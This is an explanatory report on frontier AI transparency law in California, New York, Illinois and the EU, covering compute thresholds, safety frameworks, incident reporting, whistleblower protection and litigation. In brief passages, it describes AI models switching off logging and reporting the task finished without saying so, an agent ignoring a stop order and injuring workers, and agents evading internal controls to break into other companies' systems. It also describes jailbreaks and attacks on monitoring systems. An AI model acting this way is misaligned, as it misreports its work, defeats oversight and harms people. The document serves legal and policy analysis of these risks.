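# Transparency and compliance duties for large companies developing frontier AI

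## What frontier developers know and what transparency means

Transparency and compliance duties for frontier AI are the rules and promises under which companies that build the most capable AI models tell others about the risks of those models. They apply to a small number of very large firms and cover safety plans, test results and accidents. They also concern whether what the companies say about risk is true. In AI, "transparency" can also mean explaining how a model's inner workings produce an answer, or labelling pictures and text as machine-made, but these duties do not cover either of those.

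### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, able to write, program and analyse across many subjects, that is among the most capable of its time. The research group Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it ranked in the top five by training computation when it was released. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Under both definitions, the boundary moves as new models are released. Legislators have preferred a fixed amount of training computation, which a company can check before it starts training. The threshold is 10^26 operations in California and 10^25 in the European Union.

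The operations, called FLOP, are single steps of arithmetic on a computer. Training exposes a model to data and repeatedly adjusts its billions of numerical parameters, and every adjustment requires arithmetic. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations a second and performs about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that pace, 10^26 operations would take roughly 530,000 such chips running for a week, or 10,000 of them running for a year.

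Heim and Koessler defend training computation as a first filter on practical grounds. It rises with capability, since researchers have found that models predict data better, in a regular way, as training computation increases (the "scaling laws"). A company can estimate the figure before training, when there is no model yet to test for dangerous abilities. Firms that rent out chips can check it without seeing trade secrets. And because computation costs money, a high threshold spares small developers.

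Training computation is still a crude measure. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that refinements after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in computation would. Better algorithms also keep lowering the amount of computation that a given ability requires. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, adds that developers now also gain capability by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, which a training threshold misses. A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. Training computation has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, so Epoch AI expects that regulators will have to supervise a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. Heim and Koessler conclude that the threshold should be used to identify who gets a closer look, and tests of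 the model itself to determine which safeguards it needs.

Few companies can pay for work on this scale. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which stops at mid-2025, has 33 entries, and 23 of them come from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The rest include models from Mistral in France and from ByteDance and Huawei in China. The cost has risen steeply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

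Outsiders often cannot establish even how much computation went into training a model, the figure that decides whether a law applies. Epoch AI rates nine of its 33 entries as high-precision, and none of the nine is a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Where a developer publishes too little, Epoch estimates the figure from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch tried this method on models whose true figure it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, Epoch's probable range is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations, which includes California's threshold.

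### What a developer knows that outsiders do not

Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up along the way and how the model did in internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues observe that much of this never leaves the company. The tests matter a great deal for severe risks. Before a release, developers check for dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model can give a novice real help towards a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The company has every transcript, while outsiders get a summary. Brundage and colleagues point out that public summaries rarely include the exact test conditions, reasons to think the result holds outside the test, or any sign of whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Independent researchers can probe a released model themselves, but they cannot rebuild one to see where a problem came from, because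 development costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Models used only inside the company are even harder for outsiders to observe. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that these models generate none of the signals that public products do, such as user complaints, independent research and press coverage. Internal versions may also be riskier. Companies sometimes use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and an internal system may have access to the company's code or be able to start training runs.

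Kwon and Casper count a model as internally deployed only if the developer alone can use it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, include any model that does sensitive jobs inside the company, such as generating training data or evaluating other models, whether or not customers can also buy it. The second definition seems better for disclosure, because selling a model to the public doesn't remove the risk that it will corrupt its successor's training.

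Companies tend to discover security weaknesses when they let someone look for them. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States, working with unreleased versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety filters, found "universal jailbreaks", inputs that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies used those findings to strengthen the filters. Publishing the findings before then would have given attackers instructions for defeating the safeguards.

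Developers may also know of incidents in which a model has already done harm or come close. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had got past its internal controls and compromised the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic has reported that Claude models broke into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Yet *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad American duty to tell the public about alarming behaviour that a company discovers in testing. Existing law mostly applies when such behaviour has particular consequences, such as a leak of personal data or a loss that matters to investors.

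Companies have reasons to withhold some of this information. Disclosing how much computing goes to internal use reveals strategy to rivals and, as Charnock and colleagues warn, may push them to speed up. A detailed account of monitoring helps people evade it, and could also help a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend) do so. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company is withholding a trade secret or a bad result. Disclosure rules try to address this mainly by giving different people different amounts of information.

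### Who learns what, and what the company owes them

The public, including customers, journalists, investors and independent researchers, reads what a company posts on its website. In June 2025, an expert group advising California said developers should be open about risks and the measures against them, cybersecurity practices, assessments before release, effects after release, and how they obtained their training data (Inside Global Tech, *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation*, 2025). The group expected public disclosure to promote both trust and accountability. Brundage and colleagues doubt that publication alone can do this, because many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

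A regulator is a public authority that can receive material in confidence. In California companies report to the Office of Emergency Services, and in the EU the supervisor is the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. Regulators learn more than the public does, but Kwon and Casper found that the California and New York laws entitle them only to summaries of risk assessments, not to the underlying test data, and that neither law sets up an independent means of checking the summaries. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the California approach more favourably in *Trust but Verify* (2026). They say that companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify the claims. If Kwon and Casper have read the statute correctly, verification is so far the weaker part of this approach.

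An auditor is an outside expert whom the company lets in under agreed terms. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR this kind of access to their most capable internal models, including the raw working text that a model produces before its answer, and to non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which confidential facts could be published, but they had no right to veto the joint public report. Any of them could have withdrawn partway through without METR disclosing it. Brundage and colleagues want deeper audits to become routine, with the full findings going to the company's board, and in some cases to a regulator, and a redacted version to everyone else.

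What a company owes these audiences takes three forms, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the state's frontier AI law, contains them all:

- **To publish.** A large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must post a safety framework, which sets out how it tests for severe risks and what it does about them, and a transparency report with each new frontier model.
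- **To report.** It must notify the state of serious incidents within a deadline, and send in summaries of the risks from its internal use of models.
- **To be truthful.** It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its own framework. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Suppose a large developer runs a safety test of 200 tasks to see whether an unreleased model will evade monitoring. In twelve of them, the model switches off the logging software and reports the job finished without mentioning that it did so. The company retrains the model, tests it again with better results, uses it internally for three months and then releases it.

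Under the California law, the public would learn nothing until the company released the model. The company's transparency report would then have to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The report might mention the twelve failures only in one sentence about "low rates of oversight evasion, since reduced". The company could also redact details to protect trade secrets or security, as long as it described the kind of information it had removed and explained why. If it never released the model, it would not have to publish a transparency report on it.

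The Office of Emergency Services could find out earlier, because large developers send it a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The summary is confidential and exempt from the state's public records act. The company would not have to file an incident report, because the statute's definition of a critical safety incident excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. If the model had done the same thing during ordinary work, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, the company would have had 15 days to report it.

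Only an auditor could read the twelve transcripts, compare the test conditions before and after the retraining, and ask the engineers whether the second test was easier. But the law only requires the company to describe how it approaches using outside assessors, and does not give assessors a right of entry. The duty to be truthful would apply throughout. A release document would break the law if it said the model had never evaded monitoring in testing, though a brief but accurate document probably would not.

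### From voluntary documents to binding ones

Model cards, system cards and safety frameworks all predate the transparency duties. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (October 2018) as a standard description to accompany a model, so that buyers and regulators could compare models. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the card had nine sections, including training data, performance measures and ethical considerations. The first two examples described a smile detector and a detector of toxic text. System cards also cover the product around the model, including its safeguards; OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023. The first safety frameworks came later that year, with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in September and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in December. Unlike cards, which describe existing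 models, frameworks state in advance which test results will oblige the company to add safeguards or hold back. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

Those early frameworks were voluntary commitments, public promises that no law required and that carried no legal penalty of their own. The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (the "September accord"), which six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. A company that breaks such a promise risks its reputation, whereas a legal duty binds a company whether it agrees or not, and in California a violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. California's legislators explained the move to legal duties in the statute's findings (in AGORA's copy of the law), writing that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice but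 that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice, but the duties in the AI Act apply to them either way. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), adhering to the Code gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet these duties, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

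A promise can also become legally binding after a company makes it. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they write and publish. Across the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue deceptive practices, and Merken and Scarcella note that this could cover claims about safeguards that prove inaccurate. A company could therefore be liable for describing a safeguard falsely even if it had no duty to disclose it.

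## What California, New York and Illinois require

Three American states have passed laws specifically for frontier AI. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act both take effect on 1 January 2027 and take most of their wording from California's law. An earlier and more ambitious California bill, SB 1047, would have let the state sue developers whose models caused catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the controversy over that bill helped turn state legislators away from liability and towards transparency. All three laws let each large company decide how much risk its models may pose, but require it to publish its approach and keep to it.

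### Whom the California law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, places basic duties on every frontier developer and heavier ones on large developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Operations the developer intends to use also count, so the law covers a company once it starts a large enough training run, before the model is finished. A large developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a small laboratory that belongs to a large corporation counts as large.

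The total includes any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". The text does not specify who must have carried out the original training run, so it is unclear whether a company becomes a frontier developer if it downloads a model that someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adds a little training of its own.

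Nearly every duty depends on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. (A committee analysis from the California Assembly shows that an earlier draft put the number at more than 100 people.) In that incident, the model must also do one of the following:

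- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Some events that the public might well call catastrophic are also excluded. If a model's bad medical advice killed 60 patients in separate cases, the deaths would not qualify because they would not come from a single incident or from any of the listed acts. On a plain reading, a cyberattack in which a human hacker directed the model at every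 step would not qualify either.

### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. The framework must explain how the company sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also cover how the company uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights (the model's numerical parameters) from theft, and responds to safety incidents. The remaining subjects are national and international standards, internal governance, updates to the framework, and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

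The law requires a company to describe how it "approaches" these subjects but sets hardly any minimum standards. If the law is read literally, a company that never hires outside evaluators could satisfy that item by describing a policy of not hiring them. But a company that breaks a commitment it has published violates the law. Companies therefore have an incentive to write vague frameworks, which are easier to comply with than precise ones. The legislators presumably did not want this.

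The company must review its framework at least once a year, and it may weaken the framework. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version within 30 days with a justification, which the state has no power to reject.

A company must publish the transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer must give its website, a means of contacting it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A company can include all this in a system card instead of writing a separate document. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party,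 except when the main purpose is development or evaluation.

### What goes to the state

Large developers must send summaries of internal-use risk to the Office of Emergency Services every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule. A developer that chooses another schedule must inform the office in writing but does not need its consent.

All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents. The term covers four events:

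- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

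A company has 15 days from discovering an incident to file an ordinary report. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The report form covers the date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use. Members of the public can also file reports.

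Under these definitions, the law would not require a company to tell the state that a frontier model's complete weights had been stolen if nobody had yet been hurt. That seems a serious gap, because the state could warn potential targets if it learned of the theft early. The public will learn about incidents mainly from anonymised, aggregated reports that the office must produce each year from 1 January 2027. Because the law covers so few companies, the office may find it hard to publish much without identifying one of them.

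Frontier developers may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large ones also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Companies may redact material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with other laws. They must keep the unredacted material for five years, which preserves evidence in case the Attorney General brings a case.

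### Whistleblowers and penalties

The state will have to rely on employees for much of what it finds out. The act, whose full text is in AGORA's archive, protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting, or use a contract to stop them from reporting, what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not reports to journalists.

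A large developer must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Every quarter it must share the reports with its officers and directors, but withhold each report from anyone accused in it. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to, say, a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can award the employee's legal fees and order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues.

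Only the Attorney General can sue for the act's civil penalty, which covers only large frontier developers. The amount depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, with no higher maximum for repeat offenders. A violation can be a missing or inadequate document, a forbidden statement, an unreported incident or a failure to follow the company's own framework. The act does not define how to count violations when a failure lasts for months, so the total a company could owe is uncertain.

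### A worked example

Suppose a company had $800 million in revenue in 2026 and, on 15 March 2027, releases a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. The previous year's revenue makes it a large frontier developer, and California gives it no grace period, so it must already have a framework on its website that applies to the new model. By 15 March it must also post a transparency report with the seven basic facts and the four summaries. If it has assessed the catastrophic risks of using the model in-house, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of that assessment every three months, or on the schedule it has set.

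On 3 May the company learns that an agent built on the model kept operating machinery in a customer's warehouse after staff ordered it to stop, and injured two workers. This is a loss of control that caused bodily injury, so the company must report it to the Office of Emergency Services by 18 May. If the same agent is still running elsewhere and could kill or seriously injure someone, the company must alert an appropriate authority by 4 May. The text is unclear on whether this urgent notice replaces the ordinary report, so a careful company would send both.

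The act does not require the company to tell the public or the agent's other customers about the accident. If the company comments on what the accident means for catastrophic risk, it must not mislead. If it rewrites its framework on 1 June in response, it has until 1 July to publish the new version and explain the change. Missing the 18 May deadline could cost it up to $1 million, about eleven hours of its revenue.

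If the agent had destroyed $200 million of stock, injured nobody and not deceived the company's monitors, the company would have no duty to report. The damage would fall short of $1 billion, so there would be no critical safety incident.

A company with revenue of only $50 million and no richer affiliates could still afford the training run if investors had given it enough money. It would have to publish the seven basic facts on 15 March, but it would not have to publish a framework or summaries of its risk assessments, or send the state anything about internal use. It would owe the same incident report by 18 May, or the same warning within 24 hours. It could not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against covered employees, and it would have to notify those employees of their rights, but it would not need an anonymous channel. The Attorney General could not use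 the penalty clause to fine it for missing the deadline, because that clause covers only large developers. An employee who suffered retaliation could still sue.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In her memorandum on the original bill, she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment lowered the original bill's maximum penalties, which IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports were $10 million for a first offence and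 $30 million for later ones. Earlier drafts also included outside audits and whistleblower protections, but neither survived, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The New York State Senate's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the original text with one close to California's. It defines frontier model, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident as California does. The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts accredited universities there when they do academic research.

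New York's reporting deadline is shorter than California's. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. Without the second starting point, a company could postpone the deadline by prolonging its investigation. If its model operates in New York, the warehouse company in the example would have to report there by about 6 May, twelve days before its California deadline. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same in both states.

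New York also creates an office inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that identifies their owners and contacts, and they fund the office in proportionate shares. Operating without a current statement can cost $1,000 a day. The office may write regulations and consider additional reporting or publication duties. This could be the most important difference from California, because the New York regulator can ask for more without going back to the legislature, though how far it will use this power is unknown.

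Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the first American state law to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* combines California's whistleblower channel with New York's 72-hour deadline and disclosure statement. Incident reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. The summaries in transparency reports must be machine-readable so that others can check the claims more easily.

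In Illinois, the disclosure statement and whistleblower rules apply from 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties apply from 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act gives no separate starting date for incident reports or the basic transparency report, so these duties seem to begin when the act takes effect in 2027.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
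|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
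| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under the Illinois act, a large developer must hire an outside auditor each year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have relevant expertise and gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy.

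The audit tests only whether the company has met the publication duties and followed the framework it wrote, so a company with a weak framework could still get a clean report. The company may forbid the auditor to take notes or copy documents and may require the auditor to read everything on its premises. Even the state receives only a redacted report. Still, the Illinois act will give someone outside the company a right to see the evidence, which the California and New York laws do not.

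Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine considers the laws substantially harmonised and calls them a de facto national standard. The second description seems closer for frontier developers. The laws' definitions are worded almost identically, and a company that prepares to meet the 72-hour deadline can easily meet California's 15-day deadline. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that Illinois legislators estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Few developers would withhold a product from all three. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a wider consensus on published safety frameworks, including bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

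### Whether computation and revenue pick out the right companies

The thresholds determine which companies have these duties, but critics doubt that they track danger. One objection, described by the Carnegie Endowment, is that they miss smaller models that reach worrying capabilities through more efficient training. If better algorithms let a company reach last year's most dangerous abilities with 5 × 10^25 operations, its model would fall outside all three laws, and the company would not have to publish a transparency report or report an accident.

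Revenue is an even weaker sign of danger, because a model can be dangerous before anyone has bought access to it. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and few customers would face only the basic duties, like the $50 million company above. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 does not become a large developer until 2028.

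The case for the thresholds is mostly practical. In its findings, California's legislature says it aims not to burden smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledges that their models may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can pay for a compliance department. The main advantage of computation, among those Heim and Koessler describe, is that a company can estimate it in advance. A threshold based on measured capabilities would fit the danger better, but someone would first have to test every model that might exceed it.

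California has partly answered the criticism by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether a company can work out its status before training begins, how simple that judgement is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour computation and revenue, which are easy to count, over capability. The legislature would have to make any changes. Updating the figures every year would help with the problem of efficient training, but a company with low revenue could still escape the heavier duties even if its model were dangerous.

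### Secrets, cost and the lack of checks

The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed transparency reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses and impose heavy compliance burdens. Before the bill passed, a September 2025 California Assembly committee analysis listed the trade association TechNet among the business groups that opposed it unless the legislature amended it, though the analysis cautioned that some groups' positions might not reflect recent changes.

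The objection about secrets is hard to sustain against the law as passed. A company has to publish only summaries of its tests, which it may redact, and its reports on incidents and internal use are exempt from public records requests. The burden also looks modest for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, especially if it already publishes a framework and system cards. The burden could grow as New York writes regulations and Illinois audits begin, but there is no experience with either yet.

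Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out, as Kwon and Casper also did, that the California law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement will depend on press reports, tips from whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but the enacted law does not require them. The California Assembly committee explained that the delay until 2030 would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Illinois will require audits from 2028, which will test whether enough qualified auditors exist by then.

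If enforcement relies on whistleblowers, it matters that SB 53 defines a covered employee narrowly. A product engineer who finds evidence that a model is dangerous probably isn't covered, because covered employees must be responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors aren't covered because they aren't employees. California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 expressly preserves, still protects other employees, but only when they report that someone has broken a law. Covered employees can also report a serious danger that breaks no law. Such a danger is easy to imagine, since SB 53 lets the company decide what level of risk is acceptable, and an engineer who reported it would have much less protection. New York's RAISE Act adds no whistleblower protection.

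### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. How closely a court examines a disclosure law depends on the kind of speech the law compels. For ordinary speech, the court applies strict scrutiny, under which the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest by narrow means. Few laws pass this test. For commercial speech, such as facts about a product on sale, the court usually applies a more lenient one.

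Supporters of AI transparency worry about the precedent set by *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided in 2024. California had required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that this requirement went beyond commercial speech, because it made companies express views on contested subjects, and that it probably violated the First Amendment.

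The same court is now considering a lawsuit by xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, to block AB 2013. This separate California statute has required developers of generative AI since 1 January 2026 to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI argues that the law forces it to speak and takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment, which protects property. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the law as modest but the lawsuit as worth following as a preview of constitutional arguments.

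A federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that xAI had not identified its alleged trade secrets precisely enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field, although the judge accepted that a data set could in principle be a trade secret. xAI also wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny under the First Amendment, but the judge treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. xAI came closer to winning on its First Amendment argument than on its trade secret argument.

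xAI appealed in May 2026, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, replied that facts which help consumers choose between AI models are "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, took the side of disclosure. Its brief in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large technology companies hold a monopoly on information about their systems and that transparency laws help users decide as consumers and as citizens. xAI put its case to the Ninth Circuit on 18 November, and the court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training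 data?*

A ruling for California would help SB 53's legal position but would not settle it. A model's release date and supported languages are ordinary facts about a product. Summaries of catastrophic risk are more open to challenge, because experts and politicians disagree whether such risks are real, and a company could argue that the state is forcing it to take part in that dispute. California could answer that each company chooses its own thresholds and describes only its own tests, whereas the social media law made companies address categories that the state had chosen. That answer seems fairly strong, though the state also chose the category "catastrophic risk".

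The Ninth Circuit's treatment of California's climate disclosure laws gives supporters some reason for caution. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court let the state require reports on emissions from companies' own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. The reasoning may not carry over to AI, but statements about future risk look easier to challenge than measurements. If a court struck down SB 53's risk summaries, the incident reports and whistleblower rules could remain, because the law provides that its other parts survive.

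### Federal attempts to override the states

Technology investors and the White House want the federal government to set the rules instead. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a financial interest in lighter AI regulation, argue that Congress should govern the national AI market and that states should police harmful uses within their borders. They rely on the "dormant Commerce Clause", a doctrine under which courts can strike down state laws that excessively burden trade between states, and wrote that bills then pending in California and New York risked violating it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in the magazine Reason, compares the spread of one state's rules to "environmental spill-over that can choke innovation across the country".

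The doctrine helps challengers less than this suggests. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The state AI laws, like the pork law, treat local and outside companies alike. A challenger would have to show that the burden clearly outweighs the local benefit, which is hard when the law mainly requires a few large companies to publish documents and report accidents.

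Shortly before New York enacted the RAISE Act, the White House issued an executive order that tries to limit state AI laws through Department of Justice lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding, according to IAPP. The order can put pressure on states, but the federal government needs Congress or a court to overturn their laws.

Members of Congress have drafted bills that would override state AI laws, but they disagree on what should replace them. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, proposed a House draft that would suspend state laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In mid-September, Senate negotiators were still working on a draft that would also override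 state AI laws but would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The power to block a release goes further than anything in the three state laws.

The state laws already allow federal rules to replace some of their requirements. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and California may accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting system in place of its own. New York would allow the same but require copies of the reports. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits. A federal law modelled on SB 53, without audits, would therefore not qualify in Illinois, and the state's audit duty would end only if Congress expressly overrode it or a court found that the federal and Illinois laws conflicted.

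## What the European Union requires

The European Union's AI Act requires frontier developers to give detailed evidence about their models to one regulator, the AI Office, and much less to the public. California relies mainly on publication. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

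### Duties on every provider

The Act uses the word "provider" for a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. The official text of the European Commission's *Article 53* gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and give this to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
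- give firms that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect works whose owners have reserved their rights;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Only the training summary has to be public. The Act excuses open-source providers from the two documentation duties if they publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The exception does not apply to models with systemic risk, so Meta or a Chinese laboratory could not avoid those duties by releasing its most capable model as open source.

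### Models with systemic risk

Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can use other criteria to designate a model below the threshold. *Article 52* of the Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

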